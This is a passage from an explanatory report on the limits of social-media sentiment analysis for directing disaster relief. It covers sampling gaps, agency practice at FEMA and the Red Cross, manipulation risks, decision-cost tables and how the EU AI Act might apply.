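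It is also unclear whether the posts or the funding came first. According to the paper's text, a negative shift means that the posts came first, but under its formula, a shift of −3 pairs each week's posts with the funding from three weeks earlier, which would mean that the funding came first. Even if the posts did come first, the comparison is between weeks, not places, so it could show when need rises but not which district to send help to.

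In *Mobility Inequity and Risk Response After Hurricane Helene*, He, Ma and colleagues (2026) had the data to test this directly. They used VADER to score posts on X from six south-eastern states, and obtained American Red Cross records of damaged and destroyed homes. But their two main analyses relate sentiment to how much people travelled after the storm, and neither includes the damage records.

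The relationship between sentiment and travel was weak. The odds of an increase in trips were about 20 per cent higher in counties where all posts were positive than in counties with an average score of zero, with a 95 per cent range of 1 to 42 per cent. The true range is probably wider, because the analysis covers 20,324 neighbourhoods but gives every neighbourhood in a county the same sentiment score. The link is also little guide to need because, as He and colleagues point out, extra trips can mean that people are fleeing or that they can still get to the shops, and fewer trips can mean that people are trapped or well prepared.

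It is also easy to read too much into a map of their city scores. Palatka in Florida scored exactly +1, which the paper takes as a sign of "relative mental stability", while Douglas and Dublin scored −1. (The paper places both in Florida, but they are probably the Georgia towns of those names.) Scores this extreme are most likely where there are only a handful of posts.

The California fires provide another rough check. Ma and colleagues' adaptive model rated Los Angeles far more negative than Altadena, although one of the two worst fires burned in Altadena and most of Los Angeles didn't burn. Mistral rated Altadena the most negative of the three cities, which fits the damage better. Three cities are too few to calculate a useful correlation, but an official who relied on the adaptive scores would have sent help to Los Angeles first.

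Mood can also recover long before a town does. *Quantifying societal emotional resilience to natural disasters from geo-located social media content* (2022) found that sentiment on Twitter fell during four hurricanes and returned to normal one to two weeks after landfall. Rebuilding a house takes much longer. In *Temporal dynamics of teen crisis help-seeking following hurricanes* (2026), a study of a crisis text line in Louisiana, a third of the conversations took place more than a year after a hurricane, partly because that period was much longer than the earlier ones. The study doesn't attribute the distress to the hurricanes. Still, an agency that closed its support services when sentiment on Twitter returned to normal would probably close them too soon.

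### Calm requests and angry spectators

The invented posts below show why correct sentiment labels can be a poor guide to need. The middle column gives the label most annotators would probably choose.

| Post | Sentiment | What a relief team could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Two adults and a baby upstairs at 9 Weir Lane, water rising, boat please | Neutral | Someone needs rescuing, and where |
| Bless whoever left bottled water on our step, that's us sorted till tonight | Positive | A household will need water tomorrow |
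| God watch over Mill Road tonight | Positive | Something may be wrong on Mill Road |
| Grew up in Hartwell, can't stop crying at these pictures | Negative | Nothing, if the writer has moved away |
| Minister flew over for ten minutes and went home for dinner. Disgraceful | Negative | Nothing about what the writer lacks |
| Sixth day without power and the baby's milk has gone off | Negative | The power is out and a baby needs milk |

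The last post is the kind Alam and colleagues had in mind. But a team that read only the negative posts would find that one, waste time on two others, and miss the family on Weir Lane. Real systems make the same mistake. The system built by Belcastro and colleagues labelled the appeal for nappies and clothing at the Austin stadium as positive.

The category counts in *DisImpact* show how rarely posts ask for essentials. Only about 4 per cent of the hurricane posts and 0.4 per cent of the wildfire posts requested food, water, shelter or similar supplies. Posts about emotional distress made up about 7 and 4 per cent. In the wildfire data, they outnumbered the requests by almost nine to one, so a rise in distressed posts could easily hide a rise in requests. (Each post has only one category, so a distressed request for water counts as one or the other.)

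Gratitude is a more complicated case, because people usually thank someone only after help has come. If two villages suffer the same damage and volunteers reach only one of them, that village will post more thanks and have a lower share of negative posts. The difference then shows which village still needs help, but only if the two are alike in other ways, such as how many journalists write about them and how angry residents already were with the council.

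Posts from farther away don't always express more grief, either. Alam and colleagues cite a study of images posted after the 2015 Nepal earthquakes, which found that people around the world emphasised relief and recovery, while local people emphasised suffering and damage.

### People who don't post

A sentiment reading leaves out everyone who posts nothing. Ma and colleagues summarise several studies of who is missing. White users were overrepresented in disaster discussions on Twitter, and Black and Hispanic users were underrepresented, though the gaps varied by region. Older people face barriers to taking part online. Cities and richer communities usually produce more posts than rural areas and vulnerable groups.

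People who post can still be missed because of the language they use. In the humanitarian classifier that Alam and colleagues used for Hurricane Maria, the definition of "irrelevant" included any tweet not in English. Maria devastated Puerto Rico, where most people speak Spanish, so a Spanish request for water would have counted as irrelevant under that definition.

Disasters also stop people from posting or texting, often those hit hardest. Alam and colleagues collected 6.7 million tweets about Harvey but only 1.1 million about Maria, even though Maria left many people without homes, electricity, food or drinking water. Part of the gap comes from the search terms, because "Harvey" on its own also matched thousands of tweets about the comedian Steve Harvey. Loss of power and phone service probably explains some of it too. The Louisiana study raises the same possibility for its text line,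 where only 2 per cent of conversations took place during an active hurricane. That share would be small anyway because hurricanes last only a few days, but lost phone service, evacuation and more urgent priorities may have reduced it further.

A simple formula shows how much silence can distort a reading. Suppose each person who is online writes one post. Then:

error = share of residents offline × (negative share online − negative share offline)

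If 80 per cent of a district is offline, 30 per cent of the people online are negative, and 70 per cent of those offline would be negative if they could post, the dashboard will show 30 per cent when the true figure is 62 per cent. The error is 0.8 × (0.3 − 0.7), or −0.32. When the power comes back and everyone posts, the reading will jump to 62 per cent if nobody's mood has changed, so the district will appear to get worse even though its situation has improved.

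Opinion pollsters correct uneven samples by weighting. If a group makes up 20 per cent of residents but writes 5 per cent of the posts, each of its posts gets a weight of 4. This can correct for some groups posting more than others, but only if the analyst knows which group each writer belongs to, and posts on X rarely reveal that. Weighting also can't correct for differences between the members of a group who post and those who don't. For example, the older residents who are still online after a storm may well be the ones whose homes are dry, in which case giving their posts more weight would increase the error.

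Ma and colleagues added phone-movement data partly to depend less on who posts on social media, but He and colleagues note that such data also underrepresent older people and other disadvantaged groups.

Sending help according to the number of requests may leave areas that send few requests waiting longer. *Uncertainty-aware Predict-Then-Optimize Framework for Equitable Post-Disaster Power Restoration* (2025) used records from Tallahassee, Florida, in 2018. Areas that sent ten or fewer repair requests had power outages 34 per cent longer than areas that sent more. The paper attributes this to ranking areas by the number of requests. That is plausible, but areas with few requests may also have fewer customers or be harder for crews to reach, and the comparison doesn't separate these causes.

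Some evidence suggests that vulnerable communities do ask for help online. *Social Media for Emergency Rescue*, a study of rescue requests on Twitter during Harvey, found that the communities sending more requests were more vulnerable, both environmentally and socioeconomically. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use such requests, but it doesn't show that those communities asked as often as they needed to. The floods may have hit them so much harder that even a large number of requests understated their need.

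Mihunov, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Social media and volunteer rescue requests prediction with random forest*, also looked for unfairness in Harvey data. They trained a model to predict rescue requests and checked it against nine sensitive attributes, using three definitions of fairness. They found no obvious bias, apart from a minor problem with a measure of housing and transport vulnerability. But a model can pass a fairness test based on requests and still miss need. If a neighbourhood has no phone signal and sends no requests, a model that predicts none there is accurate, even if people need rescuing.

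### What researchers can still sample

Since 2023, it has also become harder to know which posts are missing. In 2017, Alam and colleagues could collect millions of tweets through a free stream of about 1 per cent of everything on Twitter. *DisImpact* describes how X replaced free academic access with expensive plans in 2023. Erokhin and Komendantova, in *Social media data for disaster risk management and research* (2024), warn that changes in access rules and in what researchers may search for can bias a sample.

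Even studies of the same storm now use different platforms. For Hurricane Helene, Ma and colleagues got posts from X through a commercial monitoring service, while *DisImpact* used Reddit, TikTok and YouTube. About 81 per cent of the relevant hurricane posts in *DisImpact* came from TikTok, so a total for all three platforms would mostly describe TikTok users.

Sentiment differs between platforms, so a change in the mix of platforms can change the overall reading. In the hurricane collection *MASH*, most posts were negative or neutral, but TikTok had the highest share of positive ones. Suppose 40 per cent of Reddit posts and 15 per cent of TikTok posts about a flood are negative. If the collection changes from half Reddit and half TikTok to one-fifth Reddit and four-fifths TikTok, the overall negative share falls from 27.5 to 20 per cent, even though sentiment on each platform is unchanged.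 An agency can avoid this by plotting each platform separately, although each line will still move if different people start using the platform.

Subject matter also differs by platform. In the *DisImpact* hurricane data, 17 per cent of Reddit posts were about lost income, housing and other economic disruption, compared with 5 per cent on TikTok and YouTube. TikTok posts averaged only 21 words of text, since the main content is the video. A text classifier would therefore miss a flooded kitchen shown in a video captioned "day 3".

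Some of the most useful requests for help may be posted where a keyword search won't find them. During the 2010–2011 Queensland floods, residents set up Facebook groups to ask for help and report closed roads (Erokhin and Komendantova). In *The changing social media landscape and its implications for disaster response*, Wood (2025) argues that emergency managers need to plan now for fair and effective digital communication because social media is changing again. Tweets per person correlated with damage during Hurricane Sandy in 2012, but that relationship may no longer hold for posts on X, since the platform's users and the data outsiders can collect have changed.

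### Sentiment as a measure of trust

Supporters of sentiment readings can reply that mood is worth measuring for its own sake. Erokhin and Komendantova, for example, suggest that knowing a community's emotional state helps officials adjust the tone and content of their messages, keep people calm and build trust. Trust has practical effects. In their COVID-19 research, they found that misinformation on Twitter reduced trust in health authorities and made people less likely to follow health guidelines.

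Sentiment classifiers are more useful to a press officer than for deciding where to send boats, because public anger matters to a press officer even when the angry person has food and a dry house. But the overall share of negative posts is the wrong figure to use. If 20 of 100 Hartwell posts are negative, they might be about the council, the water company or the rain. Stance detection, which records what a post is for or against, would separate these. The council could then distinguish complaints it can answer, such as those about missing pumps, from complaints about the weather.

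Even then, the figure describes only the people who post, and a few very active users can dominate it. An agency could check it by asking a random sample of residents whether they trust the response and comparing their answers with the posts. Surveys are difficult soon after a disaster, as He and colleagues point out, when people are dealing with trauma and recovery. The agency could still survey residents a month later and ask how they felt at the time. Their memories won't be perfect, but the survey would include people who never posted.

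### Looking for requests and damage directly

Classifiers that search for requests or damage don't have to infer need from mood. They are far from accurate, as the results of Molek and colleagues on urgent requests show, but their output is easier to check than a district's score of 36 per cent negative, because a volunteer can phone the person who asked for a boat at 9 Weir Lane.

The choice of categories also affects whether a classifier can show where people need help. The humanitarian classifier in the 2018 hurricane study did fairly well on "donation and volunteering", with an F1 score of 0.74, but that category mixes requests with offers. A town where many people are offering food could get similar results to a town that is short of it. Later researchers have therefore separated requests from offers.

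Newer systems are designed to extract the details responders need. *Extracting Disaster Impacts and Impact Related Locations in Social Media Posts* describes a post about an earthquake in Pakistan-administered Kashmir that names five places, including a damaged canal, the dam that feeds it and the region it irrigates. The post reports no damage to the dam or the irrigated region, so a program that mapped every place name would send people to two wrong places. The researchers fine-tuned an LLM to pick out what had happened and where, and it had an F1 score of 0.69 for impacts and 0.74 for affected places. These scores are good enough for giving a person a list to check, but not for sending out crews automatically.

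The best evidence that direct reports can add new information comes from Hurricane Harvey. Rice University's *Social media provide critical information missed by FEMA* (2018) describes a study in which 46 per cent of the damage estimates based on tweets were missing from FEMA's estimates. In *Social Media for Emergency Rescue*, 41 per cent of the 824 rescue requests that researchers could map came from areas that FEMA had classed as having minimal flood risk. Responders relying on official models and flood maps would have had little reason to look there. A sentiment map might have marked those areas as more negative, but it wouldn't have supplied the addresses.

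These systems also miss many people who need rescue. About half of the rescue requests in the Harvey study either lacked necessary information or didn't use the hashtags and accounts that rescuers were watching. The 824 mapped requests can account for only a small share of the more than 60,000 rescues FEMA counted after the storm, even though one request can cover a whole family.

Classifiers that detect need also can't find people who are offline. The number of posts from a district may be more useful for finding them than what the posts say, as long as analysts compare it with the district's normal number. A sharp rise may indicate damage, as it did during Sandy, and a sharp fall may mean that the power or the phone network has failed. If a district usually produces 200 posts a day and has produced 12 since the storm, someone should check on it in person, even if the sentiment of all 12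 is positive.

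## How do agencies use these readings, and what can go wrong when they act on them?

Public documents from the US government and the American Red Cross describe sentiment mainly as a guide to what agencies should tell people. In these documents, agencies do not appear to base decisions about where to send supplies or rescuers on sentiment readings. The United Nations, the World Health Organization and the Chinese government also monitor public opinion online, and their practices may differ.

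### What agencies have done with sentiment

FEMA's communications office distinguishes between "public perception" and "operational" monitoring, according to Smith's *Mapping the Social Media Journey of Disaster Survivors*, a FEMA slide presentation from 2017 or later. Public perception monitoring, which includes sentiment, covers praise and criticism of FEMA and the public's emotional state. Operational monitoring covers matters such as shortages and the state of critical infrastructure.

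A surviving example is FEMA's *Hurricane Dorian Social Listening Report* from the afternoon of 4 September 2019, which circulated among external affairs staff. Its section headed "Public perception/sentiment" contains no scores. An analyst wrote that most residents of North and South Carolina were anxious, mainly because they remembered Hurricane Florence, while some thought people had panicked over nothing. That is more helpful to a press officer than "36 per cent negative" because it explains the mood. The facts a relief team could use, such as a full shelter in Augusta and petrol stations running low in Hardeeville, are in other sections and came from news reports and local officials.

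FEMA's operational monitoring uses individual posts. Under DHS's *Operational Use of Publicly Available Social Media Internet Sources for Situational Awareness* (2016), a legal notice from FEMA's parent department, staff in FEMA's watch centres can search public posts by keyword and hashtag. If a post suggests that someone may die, they can pass the person's name and location to first responders. The notice doesn't mention sentiment. Nextgov's *FEMA tunes into social media for operations* (2016) reported that FEMA did not intend the programme as a "virtual 911". FEMA also sends communications specialists to major disasters, where they check social media daily and pass survivors' posts to experts, according to FEMA's *Social Media and Emergency Preparedness* (2025).

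DHS built a sentiment classifier called SenTop to analyse survey answers about government contracting, and one person ran it on request. DHS had stopped using SenTop by December 2024, when it last updated its *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025). The inventory listed three AI tools at FEMA, none of which measured sentiment. One found damaged buildings in aerial photographs, one drafted answers to questions about the budget, and one, a pilot, helped local governments write plans for reducing disaster risk.

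The American Red Cross came closer to using social media for relief decisions. In 2012 it opened a monitoring centre in Washington, a few feet from the people who run its operations, according to HuffPost. Occupational Health & Safety's *Red Cross Launches Social Media Command Center for Disaster Relief* (2012) reported that tests during tornadoes in the Midwest had helped staff decide where to position workers. But the heat maps in those tests showed where people were posting most and what they were posting about, not how they felt. Volunteers at a later centre in Dallas looked for key words and phrases to find neighbourhoods in need, according to NBC DFW.

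*Engage and Mobilize!* (Purohit, Buntain and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 150 emergency professionals in the United States and Europe in 2022 and interviewed 11 of them. It concluded that using social media to inform agencies' decisions was no longer unusual, and that local agencies valued it especially highly for judging the extent of a disaster and communicating with the public. The practitioners' difficulties included incomplete information, trouble locating events, and uncertainty about why people had posted. This is good evidence that agencies read posts, but it doesn't show that they use sentiment classifiers.

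### What emergency managers are offered now

Texas A&M University's *Researchers develop AI tool to improve crisis communication* (November 2026) describes an LLM that sorts posts by type of event, by whether they are informative, and by type of humanitarian information. The tool is one of the newest, and it doesn't appear to measure sentiment. An emergency manager could use it to find reports of damage or requests for rescue, but the developers haven't yet used it during a disaster.

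They plan to turn it into an agent that emergency staff can talk to. This could bring back the problems of sentiment readings in another form. If an official asks "Which district is worst off?", the agent will have to weigh a few calm requests against many angry posts, and the official may not know how it weighed them. "List the posts from Hartwell that ask for medicine" is a safer request because anyone can check the answer.

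In *AI and the Future of Emergency Management*, Jensen, Riposo and colleagues (2026) identified 1,179 AI products from 717 companies that could support emergency work in the United States. Just over half were for responding to disasters, and more than 40 per cent of the total were general-purpose software not designed specifically for emergencies. The researchers didn't test how well any of the products worked. The number of products is also not evidence of wide use, because they found that most state and local emergency offices were still in the earliest stages of adopting AI.

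When a vendor does advertise sentiment analysis, the purpose may again be to gauge public perception. Blackbird.AI's *A Storm of Disinformation Impacts FEMA and Victims of Hurricane Milton* describes ranking stories about FEMA and the 2024 hurricanes by signals that include negative sentiment and bot activity, to estimate how much each story may affect public opinion. Other monitoring products detect events instead. For example, the US Department of Energy uses Dataminr's software to get information about incidents, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department offloads some emergency operations to AI*.

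Buyers have little independent evidence of how well these products work. Mary Jo Flynn-Nevins, an officer of the International Association of Emergency Managers, warned that vendors often demonstrate products with "controlled scenarios and clean data" (Daftari, 2026, *As disaster costs rise, tech firms target emergency response*). An agency could ask the vendor to run the product on posts from the agency's last flood, with the typos, reposts and jokes left in.

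### Managing the criticism instead of the disaster

Agencies also pay attention to their own reputations. During Hurricane Dorian, the US weather and ocean agency NOAA was caught up in a row after someone altered an official forecast map to suggest Alabama was in danger. In the email *Social media reaction*, Miller, NOAA's director of digital media, told colleagues that the map still dominated mentions of the agency on Twitter. Most of those posts criticised the administration, while the few comments on Facebook included none critical of NOAA. Smith's slides for FEMA list "Reframe the blame narrative" as an opportunity for messages, next to advice to be open about what is known and unknown.

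Press offices normally track criticism, and neither document shows that anyone neglected a storm to do so. The foreseeable danger is that officials start treating a sentiment reading as a target. Hartwell's negative share would fall if the council sent pumps to Mill Road, but it would also fall if the council posted enough cheerful announcements under the hashtag, which is much cheaper. An official whose performance is judged by the figure has a reason to choose the announcements.

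People's opinions can also affect who gets help. The DHS Privacy Office (2025) investigated FEMA after media reports alleged that the agency had directed workers to skip certain homes. The office described an "overreach" involving information about residents' political affiliation, during Hurricane Milton in 2024 and as far back as Hurricane Ida in 2021. No classifier was involved, but software that labels posts as for or against a government could produce a list of critics in minutes, without home visits. Agencies should therefore keep such labels away from the staff who allocate aid.

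Monitoring may also discourage people who need help from posting. The 2016 FEMA notice allows DHS to share the collected information internally for law enforcement and immigration work. FEMA says it collects personal details only in narrow circumstances, such as when a life may be at risk, and removes them from its reports after alerting responders. A family afraid of immigration officers may not know about or trust those limits, and so may decide not to post its address. The notice doesn't document any case of this happening.

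### Vocal districts and calm readings

If an agency allocates aid according to negative posts, the districts that post most will probably get too much of it. This is a prediction about sentiment readings, but a similar problem has been documented in Tallahassee, where areas that sent few repair requests waited longer for power.

Suppose a council has seven pumps for two equally flooded districts. Northside has 200 posts, 60 of them negative, and Southside has 20 posts, 10 of them negative. Dividing the pumps by the number of negative posts gives Northside six and Southside one. Dividing them by the share of posts that are negative (30 per cent in Northside, 50 per cent in Southside) gives Northside about three and Southside about four. Southside's share comes from only 20 posts, so three more complaints or thank-yous could change the second split, even though it looks fairer. The number of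 flooded streets would be a better basis than either.

The division can also reinforce itself. When pumps arrive in Northside after a day of complaints, its residents learn that complaining brings help, while Southside's residents, whose posts brought nothing, may stop posting.

A calm reading can do more harm than an angry one because it gives staff a reason not to investigate. FEMA's Dorian report shows how easily this could happen. On 4 September, there were fewer posts about the storm than the day before, and most of Florida was returning to normal, but forecasters expected parts of coastal South Carolina to have their worst flooding in 30 years. An official who saw only the falling national count could have concluded that the danger was passing. FEMA's analysts avoided that mistake by writing about each state separately and reporting the anxiety in the Carolinas.

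No agency appears to have published a case in which a calm sentiment reading led it to withhold help, but such a case would be hard to find. A needless visit leaves a record, such as a driver's log, but when nobody visits a district, there may be no record that a reading influenced the decision.

### Delay and manipulation

*The Role of AI in Meeting a Great Emergency Management Challenge* (Yeung, 2024) describes how police and government agencies had to spend time countering conspiracy theories after Hurricane Helene, including a claim that someone had bulldozed land to hide bodies. A sentiment dashboard could add to this burden, because a shocking rumour raises the share of negative posts and someone then has to find out why.

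Residents can lose time too. In a 2010 survey for the American Red Cross, which Purohit and colleagues cite, 80 per cent of respondents expected national emergency agencies to monitor social media so that they could respond promptly. Someone who knows that the council monitors posts may write "water on the stairs" and wait instead of phoning. If the council only counts the post as one of 23 negative posts when calculating a percentage, nobody may read it. An agency that advertises its monitoring should therefore tell residents clearly that posting does not replace an emergency call.

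The dashboard may also be unavailable when staff most want it. Jensen and colleagues found that most of the products they examined needed continuous internet access and a supply of data, and a disaster can interrupt both. About two-thirds of the companies didn't advertise 24-hour technical support.

People could manipulate a relief agency's sentiment reading, though the sources describe no confirmed case. As with the invented cries for help in Hartwell, a few posts could be enough. If a dashboard flags any district where at least 30 per cent of posts are negative, a village with four negative posts out of 20 would need only three invented complaints to be flagged. Residents may also exaggerate without malice, writing more angrily than they feel because they believe that the council responds only to anger. Keeping the threshold secret helps a little, but people can work it out by watching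 which districts get visits.

Someone could also use false posts to make a district look calm. For example, a contractor who has failed to deliver water has a motive to post thanks for it. Such posts may be harder to notice because officials are less likely to investigate good news.

### One reading, two decisions

Whether a reading is good enough depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose a region has 100 districts, ten of which need help, and the dashboard flags six of those ten and 18 of the other 90. These error rates are for whole districts, not single posts, and they are optimistic because they assume that negative posts are more common where people need help.

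Count each needless visit as a cost of 1, and each missed district as a cost of M. Then:

total cost = needless visits + M × missed districts

The table compares two uses. In the first, a communications officer visits districts where people are confused about how to claim aid. Missing a district inconveniences residents, but they can ask again next week, so M is 5. In the second, a crew looks for people trapped by water, and M is 50.

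| Rule | Needless visits | Missed districts | Cost for aid advice (M = 5) | Cost for rescue (M = 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit nobody | 0 | 10 | 50 | 500 |
| Visit flagged districts | 18 | 4 | 38 | 218 |
| Visit every district | 90 | 0 | 90 | 90 |

For aid advice, following the classifier's flags gives the smallest total loss. For rescue, following the same flags, with the same errors, is dangerous. It gives more than twice the loss of visiting every district, because the harm from missing four districts outweighs that of all the wasted trips.

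Following the flags is better than staying at home if 18 + 4M is less than 10M, which means M must be above 3. It is better than visiting everyone if 18 + 4M is less than 90, which means M must be below 18. An agency only needs to decide whether missing a district is clearly more than 18 times as bad as a wasted trip, rather than find an exact value for M, and for people trapped in a flood it surely is.

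An agency may not have enough crews to visit every district at once. If it can visit 24 a day, going to the flagged districts first would reach six of the ten in need on the first day, whereas a random order would reach two or three. This is a reasonable use of the reading if nothing better is available, provided that the agency still visits the other 76 districts later. If it assumes that unflagged districts don't need a visit, it will miss the four that do.

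### What human reviewers can catch

Agencies often promise that a person will check the software's output, but the value of the check depends on what the person can see. After Hurricane Ian in 2022, FEMA used its damage model to reduce the number of buildings needing human review from more than a million to 77,000, according to the DHS inventory, and the work took days instead of weeks. The reviewers could look at a photograph and judge whether the roof was missing. But someone shown "Hartwell: 36 per cent negative" would have to read the posts to check the figure properly, and at four a minute, 10,000 posts would take almost 42 hours.

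FEMA's reviewers also checked the buildings the model had marked as damaged. That removes false alarms, but it won't find damaged houses the model missed. Reviewing only the flagged districts has the same weakness. In the example above, careful reviewers might cancel all 18 needless visits and still miss the same four districts.

Reviewers therefore need to check some districts that the software labels calm. Phoning ten of the 76 unflagged districts at random would give a 44 per cent chance of reaching at least one of the four in need. Phoning all 76 would be better, and two people could do it in a little over three hours at five minutes a call. Some calls will go unanswered after a storm, and those districts should be among the first visited.

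Under time pressure, officers may be tempted to accept whatever the sentiment map shows, a tendency called automation bias. To guard against this, the duty officer can rank the districts using emergency calls, outages and field reports before opening the map. If the officer changes the ranking after seeing the map, they write down why. This takes a few minutes and leaves a record the agency can later use to check whether the map improved any decisions. It won't help much if the officer has no other information, or if a manager will blame the officer for disagreeing with the software but not for following it.

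### Confirmation by a second source

Asking for a second source before acting sounds prudent, but for rescue it can make things worse. Suppose the region also has power-outage records, which flag eight of the ten districts in need and nine of the other 90. If the errors in the two sources are independent, the average results are:

| Rule | Needless visits | Missed districts | Cost for aid advice (M = 5) | Cost for rescue (M = 50) |
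|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage records alone | 9 | 2 | 19 | 109 |
| Visit if both sources flag the district | 1.8 | 5.2 | 28 | 262 |
| Visit if either source flags it | 25.2 | 0.8 | 29 | 65 |

For rescue, sending teams only when both the sentiment flags and the outage records indicate a need gives a loss of 262, which is worse than using the sentiment flags alone. Sending teams when either source raises a flag gives a loss of 65, the lowest of any rule. For aid advice, the outage records work best alone, and combining them with sentiment in either way increases the loss. Before paying for a sentiment dashboard, an agency should ask what the dashboard would add to the records it already has.

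The two sources are unlikely to be independent, because a power cut puts a district in the outage records and also stops its residents from posting. In the worst case, both sources would identify only four of the ten districts in need, and a rule that required both would miss the other six.

Confirmation is more useful when an agency is deciding what to send than when it is deciding whether to look. One weak sign is enough to justify a phone call or a single scout, which take little effort, while a convoy of water tankers can wait for the scout's report. The confirmation also has to come from a separate source, such as the fire station or the school on Mill Road. A television report based on a viral post adds no evidence beyond the post itself, and a second dashboard that uses the same posts will share many of the first one's errors.

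### When to ignore the reading

It is easier to ignore a misleading map if someone has written down in advance when to do so. A short rule might read as follows, with thresholds that each agency would adjust to its own records:

- A calm reading never cancels or postpones a visit.
- An emergency call, or a post that gives an address, always outranks the reading.
- Staff ignore a district's reading if its number of posts falls below half the normal level, or if copies of one text make up more than a quarter of its negative posts.
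- Staff ignore all readings after a change to the classifier or the search words, until someone has checked a new sample by hand.
- The duty officer can switch the map off without asking anyone.

In a severe storm, the number of posts may collapse across half the region, and under the rule staff would have to ignore the reading in the places they most want to know about. That is still better than using a coloured map based on the few people who have a working phone. The rule also can't detect a careful campaign that words every post differently, so direct reports have to outrank the reading even when nothing looks wrong.

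### Could the EU's rules for emergency dispatch apply?

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on "high-risk" systems, and one high-risk category is close to disaster relief. Point 5(d) of Annex III covers AI intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, to dispatch emergency first response services or to set priorities among them. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026) devote a section to this point. The Commission published the drafts on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026).

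Whether a sentiment classifier falls under point 5(d) depends on its intended use. The point probably covers a classifier that ranks districts for rescue boats, because setting priorities for dispatch is enough, even though a post isn't an emergency call. It probably doesn't cover a dashboard that helps a press office choose its messages. A classifier used to direct deliveries of bottled water or mattresses is a less clear case, since "first response" suggests police, firefighters and ambulances.

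The EU's AI Act exempts some systems that perform a preparatory task, and a vendor might argue that the reading only prepares for a human decision. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that the draft guidelines call for a narrow interpretation of the exemptions. If crews normally visit districts in the order shown on the map, it would be hard to call the map preparatory. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledge that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

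The Act's separate rules on emotion recognition don't cover these classifiers either. Those rules apply to systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as faces or voices, and the text of a post is not biometric data.

Under Article 25 of the Act, an organisation that starts using an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose takes on the duties of the system's provider. A council that bought a dashboard for its press office and then used it to decide where to send boats could therefore become responsible for testing and documenting the system. For high-risk systems, the Act also requires oversight by people who are aware of automation bias. The EU has postponed these duties, which now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, according to a summary by the central bank Latvijas Banka.
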